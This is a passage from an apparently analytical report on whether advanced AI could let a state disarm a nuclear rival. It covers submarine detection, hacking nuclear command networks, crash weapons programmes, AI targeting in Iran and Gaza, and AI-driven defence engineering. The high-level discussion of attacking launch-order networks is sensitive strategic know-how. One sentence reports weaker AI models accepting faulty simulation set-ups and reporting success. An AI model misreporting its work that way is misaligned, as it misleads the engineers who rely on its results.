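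AI can improve this trade-off by learning to recognize different kinds of noise. It can also combine longer recordings, in which random noise tends to average out while a steady hum remains. But a simple detector needs a recording four times as long to find a sound with half the power. During that time, the submarine moves and the changing ocean distorts the sound.

A patchy network has a further problem, because a submarine can move into an area that the searchers have just left. If they search at random with perfect detectors, their chance of having found it is

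P = 1 − e⁻ˢ

where e is about 2.718 and s is the area they have swept divided by the total area. Sweeping an area equal to the whole gives them a 63 per cent chance, and sweeping three times as much gives them 95 per cent. They never reach certainty, even if the submarine makes no effort to evade them.

In the most recent technical survey, *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the technologies that people most often expect to expose submarines. Sanchez found that only AI analysis of passive sonar would improve detection, and that the improvement would be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". In an earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies* (SSBNs are submarines that carry ballistic missiles), Sanchez explained that quantum and advanced acoustic sensors don't address the current technical limits, and that detection from space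 or by laser would need implausibly large advances.

Sanchez based the judgement about AI on algorithms in the unclassified literature. Navies may have better ones, and a much more capable AI could invent others, so it is hard to rule out a sudden improvement in submarine detection from software alone.

### Finding submarines without hearing them

An attacker might also work out a submarine's location from other evidence. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could infer secrets from information that nobody protects. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told them that enemies could find US forces because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". For example, AI might notice that certain ships always leave port a day before a missile submarine does. Winter-Levy adds that AI could help a state hack the systems that a rival uses to track and communicate with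 its own submarines.

Patterns like these would usually reveal a patrol area, not a position within a few kilometres. Stolen messages could reveal a more precise location, but a submarine on patrol can receive orders without transmitting, and its headquarters may know only roughly where it is.

The United States once tracked most Soviet missile submarines using sonar and intelligence, including taps on Soviet naval cables. Pimpale quotes a mid-1980s commander of the US Pacific Fleet as saying "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". This is good evidence that a navy can track a rival's submarines, but the commander also said that an American attack submarine was following each one at sea. Stefanick counts 96 American attack submarines in 1985 and 50 in 2022, and the newest Russian boats are far quieter than their Soviet predecessors. In 2018 a retired US Navy intelligence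 officer told Congress that even China's missile submarines, which are noisier than Russia's, were too quiet to find with high certainty at the start of a crisis.

The value of existing data for a disarming strike therefore depends on the rival. In a surprise attack on Russia or China, the attacker could use it to locate silos, garrisons and submarines in port, which together hold most of their weapons. Both countries also keep their missile submarines in fairly small areas near home, so even a modest improvement in detection would be useful there. Existing sensors would probably miss the most important weapons of the United States, whose missile submarines roam the open ocean, and of Britain, whose only nuclear forces are missile submarines.

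### An advance that rivals might not notice

The danger is greater if the rival doesn't notice the new software, as Winter-Levy fears. Software can then both shorten the fielding time and lengthen the warning lag.

Suppose the attacker needs one year to check new software and connect it to its missile forces, and the rival needs three years to protect its own forces. If the rival notices the breakthrough immediately, it is vulnerable for two years. If it takes four years to notice, it is vulnerable for six. Responding faster would shorten that period, but a rival that took four years to notice would still be vulnerable for three years, even if it could then protect its forces immediately.

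A rival could discover the danger by testing similar software on recordings of its own submarines, without spying on the attacker. Stefanick expects sensors and data processing to improve roughly in parallel in the United States, China and Russia, which would make such a test informative. The test would be much less reliable if the attacker's AI were far ahead, as people who predict a sudden disarming ability usually assume. In Pimpale's scenario, Russia depends on openly available models that are several years behind the best.

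Some new hardware might escape notice too. Pimpale suggests that the United States could secretly adapt Starlink satellites to detect radar echoes. The current satellites can't send strong enough radar pulses, so engineers would have to add transmitters to the next generation or use pulses from another source. Starlink satellites last only about five years, so engineers could make the change as part of normal replacement. This would take longer than installing software, but rivals might see nothing unusual.

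Secrecy also limits what the attacker can do with its advantage. As Pimpale notes, a state that announces it can disarm a rival might force the rival to give in without a war, but the announcement would also prompt the rival to protect its forces. A hidden ability is useful mainly for a surprise attack. A leader who wanted influence rather than nuclear war would eventually have to reveal it, which would end the warning lag.

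### Attacking the networks that carry launch orders

Breaking into NC3 requires even less equipment. Finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them can be done entirely on computers, and AI already does both. Pruet and colleagues say AI has improved unusually quickly at cybersecurity. Much NC3 software is old, and Pimpale thinks it almost certainly contains weaknesses.

An attacker could gain a lot from a short disruption. To launch on warning, a state has to detect the incoming missiles, tell its leaders, reach a decision, send the order and fire, all within about half an hour. These steps happen in sequence, so a delay at any one could leave missiles in their silos when the attacker's warheads arrive.

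Getting access is much harder than writing the program. States keep many NC3 systems off the internet and protect them more carefully than almost any other network. Isolation isn't a complete defence, since Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, reached computers with no internet connection. But an AI cannot study a network it can't reach. The attacker may need a spy, a careless supplier or a disgruntled former employee. Pimpale suggests that AI could help identify such people, though recruiting them could still take years.

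The attacker then has to keep its access until the strike. Winter-Levy warns that staying in a network for a long time risks detection. The defender could then repair the flaw. It might also interpret the intrusion as the start of a nuclear attack and raise its alert level, which would move launchers and submarines out of the places where they are easiest to destroy.

The rival also has several ways to send an order, often with different software and on different radio frequencies. If the attacker has an 80 per cent chance of disabling each of four independent channels, its chance of disabling all four is only 41 per cent. A flaw shared by all four would raise that chance, so states have good reason to use different software. Some channels have little that can be hacked. Pimpale thinks that buried cables to missile silos would be hard to disrupt, especially if a state laid many of them.

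The attacker can't risk testing its plan on the real network, so it has to build a model and attack that. Winter-Levy says the model can be only as good as the attacker's knowledge, which will be limited for such secret systems. AI could run millions of attacks on the model without discovering a backup radio that the attacker's spies had never heard of. The defender might also replace a component the week after a successful test. The attacker gets only one attempt, unlike criminal hackers, who can fail against one company and try another.

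These obstacles have little to do with slow military adoption. A small team that already had access to the rival's networks could use new AI at once and might prepare an attack within weeks. The rival would rely on closed networks, duplicate channels and the attacker's doubts, all of which would need to be in place beforehand.

### Retaliation without an order

Some states have prepared for the loss of their leaders and communications. British submarine commanders have procedures for judging whether a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. If they conclude that it has, they open the prime minister's sealed "letter of last resort", which may tell them to retaliate. The attacker does not know what the letter says, and can't change it by hacking a network because it is on paper in the submarine's safe.

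Russia's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, dates from the Cold War. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if an attack appeared to have destroyed the national leadership. In most accounts, people make the final decision. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the system would detect a nuclear attack and try to contact the Soviet General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order. Pimpale says the authority would pass to officers in a bunker, who could still decide against launching. He cites a retired Soviet general who said planners had considered full automation but rejected it because it risked accidental war. Experts disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed Perimeter, though it is reportedly still active.

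Fallbacks like these make an attack on communications less useful and possibly dangerous for the attacker. Perimeter is designed to detect a nuclear attack followed by a loss of contact with the leadership, so an attacker that cut off Moscow during a strike would help meet the system's conditions. A British commander might likewise treat a long silence as evidence that Britain had been destroyed.

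Switching to a fallback takes time, however. Pimpale gives a very rough estimate of 5 to 15 minutes for handing over launch authority. Such a delay could be decisive for missiles in silos, since a missile from a nearby submarine can reach them in under ten minutes. It would make little difference to an undetected submarine, which can retaliate hours or days later. A cyber attack destroys no warheads, so by itself it could delay retaliation but not disarm the rival.

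The two methods are most dangerous together, because a cyber attack that delayed the rival's orders would give the attacker more time to destroy the weapons that AI had located. The slow-adoption argument is weakest here because neither method needs much new equipment. It is especially weak against a country such as China, which keeps few submarines at sea. But even if the rival's orders were delayed by minutes or even hours, existing sonar would still lack the range to hear a quiet submarine, and without a large missile shield the attacker would have no good defence against the missiles on any submarine it missed.

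## Whether war would remove the delays

In peacetime, major American weapons take about 11 years on average to reach their first units. Under pressure from war or the Cold War, the United States has sometimes gone from a decision to a working weapon in less than half that time. An attacker that could do the same would leave its rival far fewer years to respond.

### How fast crash programmes have been

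| Programme | Start | First use | Time taken | Cost at the time | What the government accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb (Manhattan Project) | October 1941 | August 1945 | 3 years 10 months | About $2 billion | Heavy spending on methods that might fail, and no full test of the uranium bomb |
| B-29 bomber | January 1940 | June 1944 | 4 years 5 months | About $3 billion | Engine fires and fatal crashes |
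| Polaris submarine missile | December 1956 | November 1960 | 3 years 11 months | About $10 billion for 41 submarines and their missiles | Short range and unreliable warheads |
| Corona spy satellite | February 1958 | August 1960 | 2 years 6 months | About $850 million by 1972 | A dozen failed flights |
| Mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq | May 2007 | Late 2007, in large numbers | About 6 months | Nearly $50 billion | Several designs with different spare parts, most too heavy for Afghan roads |

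Like the peacetime averages, these times understate how long fielding takes. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, six years and eight months before the bombing of Hiroshima. Building a large force took longer. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and the Navy did not finish the last of its 41 Polaris submarines until 1967. An attacker that had to destroy a whole arsenal at once would need a large force.

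The quickest programme used an existing design. In the 1970s, South Africa and Rhodesia had developed vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect mine blasts. Marines in Iraq asked for about 1,200 such vehicles in February 2005, but officials did little until Robert Gates, the new defence secretary, made them the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007. Gates gave the manufacturers first claim on scarce materials, and by December they were making more than 1,000 vehicles a month. American troops had been fighting in Iraq for four years before Gates acted, so war alone had not created the urgency.

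Bomber factories took longer to reach full production. In April 1941 Ford began building a plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, to make the B-24, a bomber that had first flown in 1939. The plant completed 56 aircraft in 1942, but by 1944 it was finishing about one an hour. US output of heavy bombers rose from about 300 in 1941 to about 16,000 in 1944.

A wartime mobilisation could greatly shorten the time an attacker needs to make its interceptors. Keeping 100,000 in orbit would require about seven times SpaceX's 2025 satellite output, and American bomber output grew about fiftyfold in three years during the Second World War. But the United States was then spending more than a third of its national income on the war, and a rival would notice a mobilisation on that scale.

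### What urgency buys and what it costs

Unlimited money lets a government pursue several designs at once. In 1942 nobody knew which method would produce enough material for an atomic bomb, so the US Army paid for three ways of enriching uranium as well as for reactors to make plutonium. If each of four methods independently has an even chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94 per cent. More than four fifths of the project's money went on the factories that made the material, and about 4 per cent went to the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs.

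Developing several designs in parallel would help less in a search for submarines, because their outcomes would not be independent. Five kinds of passive sonar would all have to pick up the same faint sound through the same water.

Concurrency, or overlapping design and production, saved time on the B-29 despite serious faults. The Army ordered hundreds of the bombers before the first one flew in September 1942. Five months later, a prototype caught fire and crashed into a meat-packing plant in Seattle, killing more than 30 people. By early 1944 the factories had delivered nearly 100 aircraft, but fewer than 20 could fly, and mechanics spent weeks in Kansas repairing the rest. On average, a two-year overlap saves time if the chance of a serious fault that takes three years to fix is less than two in three.

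Germany took a similar risk, without success, on the Type XXI, a submarine that could travel underwater much faster than earlier boats. In 1943 its planners skipped the prototype and had inland steel firms build sections for shipyards to weld together. Many sections did not fit, and the yards spent months correcting them. Germany commissioned 118 of the boats, but only two left on combat patrols, both in the last days of the war, and neither sank a ship.

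Tolerance of failure mattered most for Corona. The first dozen flights failed because of faults in the rockets, the cameras or the capsules meant to return the film to Earth, but the CIA and the Air Force kept launching. In August 1960 an aircraft caught a capsule whose film covered more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined. An attacker could build radar satellites the same way, since it would lose only a satellite and a few months with each failure.

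Governments in a hurry also waive rules and lower standards. The Pentagon ordered thousands of mine-resistant vehicles before it had finished testing them. The Navy built its first Polaris submarine by adding a missile section to an attack submarine already under construction, and it accepted a missile with a shorter range than it wanted. Engineers later concluded that as many as three quarters of the warheads in one version of the missile might not have exploded. Polaris still worked as a deterrent because the Soviet Union could not count on the warheads failing, but a disarming strike with them could have left most of its targets intact.

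### Ukraine's drones

The war in Ukraine has shortened the development cycle for drones to weeks or months. Scharre told the Carnegie Council that war there is "an accelerant of innovation" and that each advance in jamming leads to new work on autonomy. When jamming cut the radio links to small drones, Russian and then Ukrainian units began steering some of them through long optical fibres, which cannot be jammed.

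Ukrainian developers can move quickly because their drones are cheap and they get results every day. In 2023 the Royal United Services Institute estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, or more than 300 a day. The United States tests its interceptors for intercontinental missiles about once a year.

Ukraine also offers this experience to foreign companies. Brave1, a government-backed organisation that supports defence firms, collects data on how the foreign companies' weapons perform in combat and sends it to them under a scheme called Test in Ukraine. Sullivan quotes its head as saying "there's no need to wait months for testing permits".

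Scharre describes something similar in Iraq and Afghanistan, where American forces deployed thousands of robots for bomb disposal and surveillance, though they had not planned to before the wars. In all these cases, soldiers had an immediate problem and could use a partial solution.

### Finding targets in Gaza and Iran

AI has sped up target selection even more than drone development. Sullivan reports that Israel's Lavender and Habsora systems helped its forces go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day, a more than 700-fold increase, but he adds that outsiders don't know how well the systems performed. The magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants and was right about 90 per cent of the time in a sample check. It also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name. The Israeli military denied using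 AI to identify militants and said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence.

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the largest known use of AI to choose targets. The Maven Smart System combined satellite pictures, drone video and intercepted signals on one map and suggested which unit could strike each target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders could use Claude to draw up lists of targets and rank them by importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

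American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say it was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. These comparisons use different baselines, and neither separates the effect of AI from the effect of more aircraft or better preparation. Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 give a clearer measure. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 war that had relied on more than 2,000.

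Most of the evidence about Iran comes from officials and the contractor. The first report on Maven's role relied on three unnamed people, according to the passage OODA Loop quotes. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well the system had performed. For *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Breaking Defense could get no specific examples of what the system had produced.

The campaign struck about 13,000 targets in 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. An official had said that Maven, with Claude, could process 5,000 a day, so finding targets probably no longer limited the campaign. The supply of weapons was a more serious constraint. American forces fired about 1,100 stealth cruise missiles, nearly as many as they had left afterwards, and more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about ten years' worth of purchases. Officials told the New York Times that replacing them would take years, although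 President Trump denied that stocks were dangerously low.

### Iran's surviving launchers

The campaign also included attempts to destroy mobile launchers, as a disarming strike would. More than a month into the war, American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to Ynetnews' *US intelligence*. Israeli officials estimated that about a quarter were operational, not counting those buried underground.

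By early May the American estimates were higher. One official told reporters that Iran had kept about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Other assessments put the figure at about 70 per cent (*U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Iran had reopened most of its underground sites, which may explain part of the rise. The White House rejected the assessments and insisted that Iran's military had been "crushed".

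If the intelligence is roughly right, Iran kept most of its launchers through weeks of bombing with the most advanced targeting software ever used in war. An attacker with nuclear weapons might do better. American planners were saving their bunker-busting bombs for possible wars with China and North Korea, so they often sealed the entrances to underground sites without destroying what was inside. A nuclear warhead could have destroyed many of those sites. But a disarming strike would have to succeed within minutes, while this campaign lasted long enough for Iran to dig out the entrances.

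Eight months after the bombing began, American officials still estimated that Iran had anywhere from 1,500 to 2,500 missiles left. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* quotes Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst, as saying such estimates can be "extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". A leader considering a disarming strike would want to know how many weapons it might miss, and the United States could not count Iran's missiles precisely even after a war.

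The worst known error of the campaign came on its first day, when an American strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a military base. Officials at first thought human error was the most likely cause, but later reports on the Pentagon's inquiry also blamed overreliance on AI. According to American reports relayed in 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), an analyst had noticed the building's new use in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not linked to the main military database. Some staff expected Maven to flag outdated entries. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or any gaps in it.

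The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), so AI's share of the blame remains uncertain. Either way, faster software had not corrected an outdated record. A similar mistake in a disarming strike could send a missile to an abandoned garrison while the launchers survived elsewhere.

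### Wartime rules without a major war

The Pentagon is trying to bring AI adoption up to wartime speed by ordering it. Its AI Acceleration Strategy, a memo of 9 January 2026, tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" (Department of War, 2026). A Barrier Removal Board meets each month and can waive testing, contracting and hiring rules. Officials who refuse the AI office's requests for data must justify themselves within seven days, and new commercial models should reach the armed forces within 30 days of their public release.

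The strategy also created seven projects, each with a single leader and a six-month deadline for a first demonstration. One, Open Arsenal, is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Another, Ender's Foundry, develops AI simulations of combat. Small teams compete and are expected to learn from failure. Corona and the Manhattan Project used the same methods, but the new projects mostly develop software.

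The results so far are mixed. Maven's user base grew from about 20,000 people in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competitive trial (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). But two years after its launch, Replicator had delivered only hundreds of small drones.

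Other parts have moved more slowly. Kane and Chaudhry found that the Pentagon had missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations and had not explained what had happened to the projects. It had also cleared seven more companies to supply AI for its most secret networks without a matching increase in the staff and facilities that evaluate their models. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early results have been disappointing.

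Adding a model to the Pentagon's systems has often taken much longer than 30 days. The Pentagon signed contracts with xAI and OpenAI in mid-2025 but did not add Grok and ChatGPT to its chatbot website until 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). At the end of February 2026, Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. In September, the Pentagon expected to finish moving its classified work to other suppliers' models by October, about seven months after the order, even though the networks already existed (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

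The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive rules that Congress has written into law. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney discusses the demand for speed alongside binding provisions in the 2026 defence act. Wartime rules can probably cut approval times for targeting software from years to months, but they cannot supply trained welders or shorten a submarine's patrol.

### A strike that happens once

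Repeated use makes unreliable weapons useful. If a drone hits its target one time in five, ten drones have an 89 per cent chance of hitting it at least once, and their makers can learn from each miss. An attacker could likewise aim several missiles at one silo. But if the attacker is wrong about where a submarine is, every missile aimed there will miss. The submarine can then retaliate, and the attacker gets no second attempt to correct the mistake.

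An attacker could still learn from smaller wars. The Acceleration Strategy counts "combat-proven operational data from two decades" of operations among America's main advantages in AI. The Iran campaign must have added thousands of pictures of launchers whose crews were trying to hide them from air attack, which could help software recognise Russian or Chinese ones. The rest of the experience transfers less well, because Iran has no submarines that carry nuclear missiles and its troops did not have to retaliate within minutes. Russia and China could also study the campaign and change how they hide.

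Wartime urgency can therefore improve the individual parts of a disarming force, such as satellites, image-recognition software and missiles. It does much less to ensure that they would all work together on the first attempt, against a rival that reacts.

### A crisis makes the target harder

War with the rival itself would create the most urgency, but it would also put the rival on alert. Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind, because most of the rival's launchers and submarines are then in garrison or in port. A state that raises its alert level sends launchers and submarines out on patrol, readies bombers for takeoff and watches more closely for incoming missiles.

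Suppose a rival has 100 mobile launchers and ten missile submarines, and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one that is out on patrol. If ten launchers and two submarines are out in peacetime, the attacker can expect to miss one launcher and has an 81 per cent chance of finding both submarines. If 80 launchers and seven submarines are out in a crisis, the attacker can expect to miss eight launchers, and its chance of finding every submarine falls to 48 per cent. To get back to 81 per cent, it would have to raise its chance of finding each submarine from 90 to 97 per cent.

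A state can raise its alert level in days, whereas even the fastest crash programmes for new weapons take years. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US Air Force kept dozens of nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock and spread others among civilian airports. The Navy sent Polaris submarines to sea from their base in Scotland. An attacker that began its crash programme in such a crisis would face dispersed forces from the start.

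The rival might not be able to stay dispersed throughout the programme. Crews tire, trucks break down and submarines need repairs, so a patient attacker could wait for the alert to end. Long alerts also cause accidents. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air in 1968, after crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered radioactive material.

War can also make a leader accept worse odds. In peacetime the alternative to a disarming strike is continued peace, so even a small chance of losing a city is a strong reason not to attack. But a leader who believes the rival is about to launch may prefer destroying 80 per cent of its missiles to facing all of them. Pimpale likewise thinks states already at war may be more willing to absorb losses. So although a crisis makes a complete disarming strike less likely to succeed, it could make a leader more willing to try an incomplete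 one.

### Wartime methods in secret

A government can use wartime methods in peacetime. The United States began the B-29 almost two years before it entered the Second World War, and it built Polaris and Corona while at peace with the Soviet Union. It hid Corona's purpose by telling the public that the rockets were for scientific research. An attacker could likewise prepare a disarming strike in secret, at the speed of a crash programme, while its rival's launchers were still in their garrisons. The option of going on alert would then give the rival little protection, because it would not know that it had a reason to do so.

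Under the Acceleration Strategy, "special initiatives" in classified annexes must also go faster, so at least one government already orders urgent military AI work in secret. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise orbiting nuclear weapons as something harmless, such as a datacentre in space, although this would violate the Outer Space Treaty. He also thinks secret preparation is risky because a single successful spy could expose it.

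Large secret programmes have leaked before. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most members of Congress knew nothing about it, but Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American work on a bomb in 1941. It later obtained detailed designs from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. Early warning is of limited use, though, to a state that needs many years to act on it. The Soviet Union had warning almost immediately but did not test a bomb of its own until August 1949.

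Wartime innovation has been so fast in Ukraine because forces discover how their systems fail under enemy fire. An attacker preparing secretly in peacetime would also have few chances to discover such failures, because nobody would be shooting at its systems.

Even so, the crash programmes are a better guide to how long a determined attacker would take than the Pentagon's usual 11 years. The atomic bomb, the B-29, Polaris and Corona each took between two and a half and four and a half years from the decision to first use. That is close to Pimpale's estimate that a whole disarming force would take two to five years with advanced AI. An attacker might well take longer than the crash programmes did, because it would need several new systems at once and in large numbers. But a rival that expected the usual delays, and planned to have its own protection ready in ten years, could be vulnerable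 for five years.

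## Whether AI could do the defence engineering itself

People did the engineering and paperwork in all the programmes described so far, even the fastest. They had to learn each project, sleep, and wait for one another's decisions. If AI could do their jobs, a government could run thousands of AI engineers day and night, and each could know what the others had decided. Past programmes would then be a poor guide to how long a future attacker would take.

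Pimpale's forecast depends on AI being able to do defence engineering itself. He expects AI to take over most programming, then a growing share of electronics, mechanical design and research. He also expects it to help with coordination, because teams on a large project often don't know what other teams have found out, and AI systems might one day share memories directly.

Urgency can make engineers work faster, but it can't quickly increase the supply of good engineers, as AI could by doing the work itself. The time saved would depend on how well AI does each kind of engineering, and on how much of the time an attacker needs to field new systems is spent on engineering.

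### What AI engineers can already do

AI has progressed furthest in software. According to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. An attacker would need software to steer radar satellites, sort sonar recordings and guide interceptors. Pimpale sees particular promise in the interceptors' kill vehicles. The current American design dates from the 1990s, its performance depends heavily on software, and engineers can test it far more cheaply than a complete rocket.

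AI has also greatly sped up some kinds of research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) gives the example of programs that predict protein shapes. Between 1994 and 2016, their accuracy on the most complex proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate they would have needed until the 2070s to match laboratory measurements, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold nearly did so in 2020. FourCastNet, an AI weather model, ran 45,000 times as fast as conventional simulations. Faster computers alone would not have achieved this speed-up before 2045.

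AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that scientists had determined over decades, and FourCastNet learned from nearly 40 years of global weather records. No navy is likely to have a comparable archive for a rival's newest submarines, so a similar advance in undersea detection might first require years of new recordings.

Generous and colleagues expect AI to change research most where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. They estimate that a small team of experts might spend a year and a million dollars on one promising idea for breaking a code, while AI could generate and test a thousand algorithms within minutes for a few hundred dollars. They also include new ways of identifying undersea vehicles in this category. That seems too optimistic here, because a computer can check a detector against old recordings in seconds, but only a trial at sea shows whether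 it finds a submarine that is trying to hide.

Physical engineering has been harder to automate. Pimpale called automated mechanical design speculative because AI made frequent mistakes in reasoning about physical objects. Tests from the autumn of 2026 show that AI can now handle single parts well. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra the design of a stent, a small mesh tube that doctors expand inside an artery. The model could change about 1,650 dimensions but had only 15 simulations to test its changes. It reduced the strain in the stent's bends by 32 per cent, for $19 in model fees. A standard industrial optimiser with the same number of simulations reduced it by about 10 per cent.

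The simulations limited the speed of this work. Each took about two hours, and most ran one after another because the researchers shared their software licences with colleagues. An AI model running a hundred times as fast would still have needed more than a day. A person also had to set up the simulation, since weaker models accepted faulty set-ups and reported success. When the researchers checked an earlier design in a more detailed simulation, its advantage in strain fell from 25 per cent to 14 per cent.

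GPT-6 Astra had more trouble making parts fit together. Zou, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the CAD Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, gave it computer-aided design (CAD) tasks from real engineering practice. It met all the listed requirements in 12 designs made from written descriptions. But of the three multi-part products it modelled from drawings, only one fitted together properly. Another had overlapping parts, and the third had missing structures and wrong dimensions. The model also rebuilt 11 existing designs in a form that engineers could edit, but only four survived all ten changes that the testers then made to their dimensions. Letting the model check its own work fixed some faults and made others worse.

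These weaknesses matter for systems integration, which takes up much of a weapons programme. An underwater drone has thousands of parts, and its designers change their dimensions many times. But the weaknesses may not last. *Can It Actually Work?* (2026) tested AI agents on 46 kinds of mechanism and found they did better when a simulator tested their designs and diagnosed the failures. But *CADWorld* (2026) gave seven agents 200 tasks in a CAD program and still found a large gap between general computer skills and reliable engineering.

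Test plans and certification papers are mostly text, so language models can draft them quickly. Factory design looks harder, because a production line is itself a huge assembly of machines that must fit together and run at matching speeds.

### A test vehicle built in months

AI has already shortened one project at the American nuclear weapons laboratories. Aires Tide is a cone-shaped vehicle that measures the conditions a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Researchers designed it with a commercial AI model running on classified supercomputers and 3D-printed parts of it. The design, building and testing took from October 2025 to March 2026, Aerospace Testing International reports, and in May researchers twice dropped the vehicle from an aircraft at 32,000 feet. 3D Printing Industry's *NNSA Unveils Aires Tide, Its First AI-Designed Flight Vehicle* reports that, according to officials,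 the project took roughly a fifteenth of the cost and a seventh of the time of traditional methods.

If those figures are right, they're impressive, but nobody has separated the effect of AI from that of the printing. Aires Tide is also simple compared with a weapon. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA, 2026), which led the project, calls it a proof of concept. It is meant to collect data, and little is lost if one vehicle fails.

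The agency's head, Williams, hopes to develop future weapons in a similar way. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* (2026), he says he wants the laboratories to be able to field new weapons quickly enough to influence an adversary's decisions. But he describes warheads as "devices whose development is measured in years" and doubts that any single solution will change that. According to Generous and colleagues, even modest changes to existing American warheads typically take a decade.

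### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only those parts of a program that they can share. The same reasoning, now known as Amdahl's law, applies to a weapons programme. If p is the share of the work that AI accelerates, measured by the time it used to take, and s is how many times faster that share becomes, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

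If design and software take 40 per cent of a ten-year programme (p = 0.4) and AI does this work 20 times as fast (s = 20), those four years shrink to about ten weeks. The other six years remain, so the programme still takes 6.2 years, a speed-up of only 1.6 times. Infinitely fast AI would save only about ten more weeks. But if AI could make 80 per cent of the work 20 times as fast, the programme would take 2.4 years. An attacker therefore gains more from AI that can help with additional kinds of work than from AI that does the same work even faster.

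Robots and automated factories could do much of that additional work. The table continues the example with invented figures for the other six years. It first shows the effect of automation making production four times as fast, then the effect if the government also drops most approvals and lets simulation replace half the testing.

| Part of the programme | Without AI | AI does design and software | Robots also speed up production | Government also cuts approvals and testing |
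|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | 4 years | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Factories and production | 3 years | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Testing | 2 years | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Contracts and approvals | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 10 years | 6.2 | 3.95 | 2.05 |

By the third case, testing takes up about half of the remaining time, though it was only a fifth of the original programme. Each improvement makes the slowest remaining step more important. To cut the programme from ten years to two, the attacker needs software, robots and a cooperative government, and must also accept weaker evidence that the system works.

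The law also implies that a sevenfold speed-up in Aires Tide required AI and printing to accelerate at least 86 per cent of the work. That is plausible for a small vehicle that a laboratory can print and drop from an aircraft, but it would be much harder for a fleet of underwater drones.

Costs follow the same pattern. Pimpale expects AI to cut the price of an American ground-based interceptor from about $70 million to $3 million, because much of that price is for design work. But each interceptor also needs a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials that AI would do little to make cheaper. The combined cost would fall from about $91 million to $24 million, a factor of less than four, compared with 23 for the interceptor alone. Pimpale suggests grouping interceptors in batteries to spread the cost of construction.

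His suggestion also shows a weakness in simple uses of the law, which treat the rest of the work as fixed even though good engineers can change what has to be built. AI might shorten production without speeding up any machine by designing a drone with fewer parts, or one that an existing car factory could make. But design often overlaps with other work. If engineers finish the software while builders are still putting up the factory, faster programming may not bring the finish date forward.

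### Robots that build factories

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* separates limits on AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from limits on automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build a factory. Better software alone could make AI superhuman, but factories would still take time to build. The main proposal for building them faster is to use robots.

Binder estimates how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do, though he thinks it is not yet close to that. He also assumes that such AI could control robots. He bases his estimate on official records of what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. Today most output goes to consumption, because extra factories would have no workers to run them. If robots did the work, an economy could put most of its output into more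 machines, including robots. Binder finds that physical output would double about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction delays. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* says the result holds even under heavy regulation.

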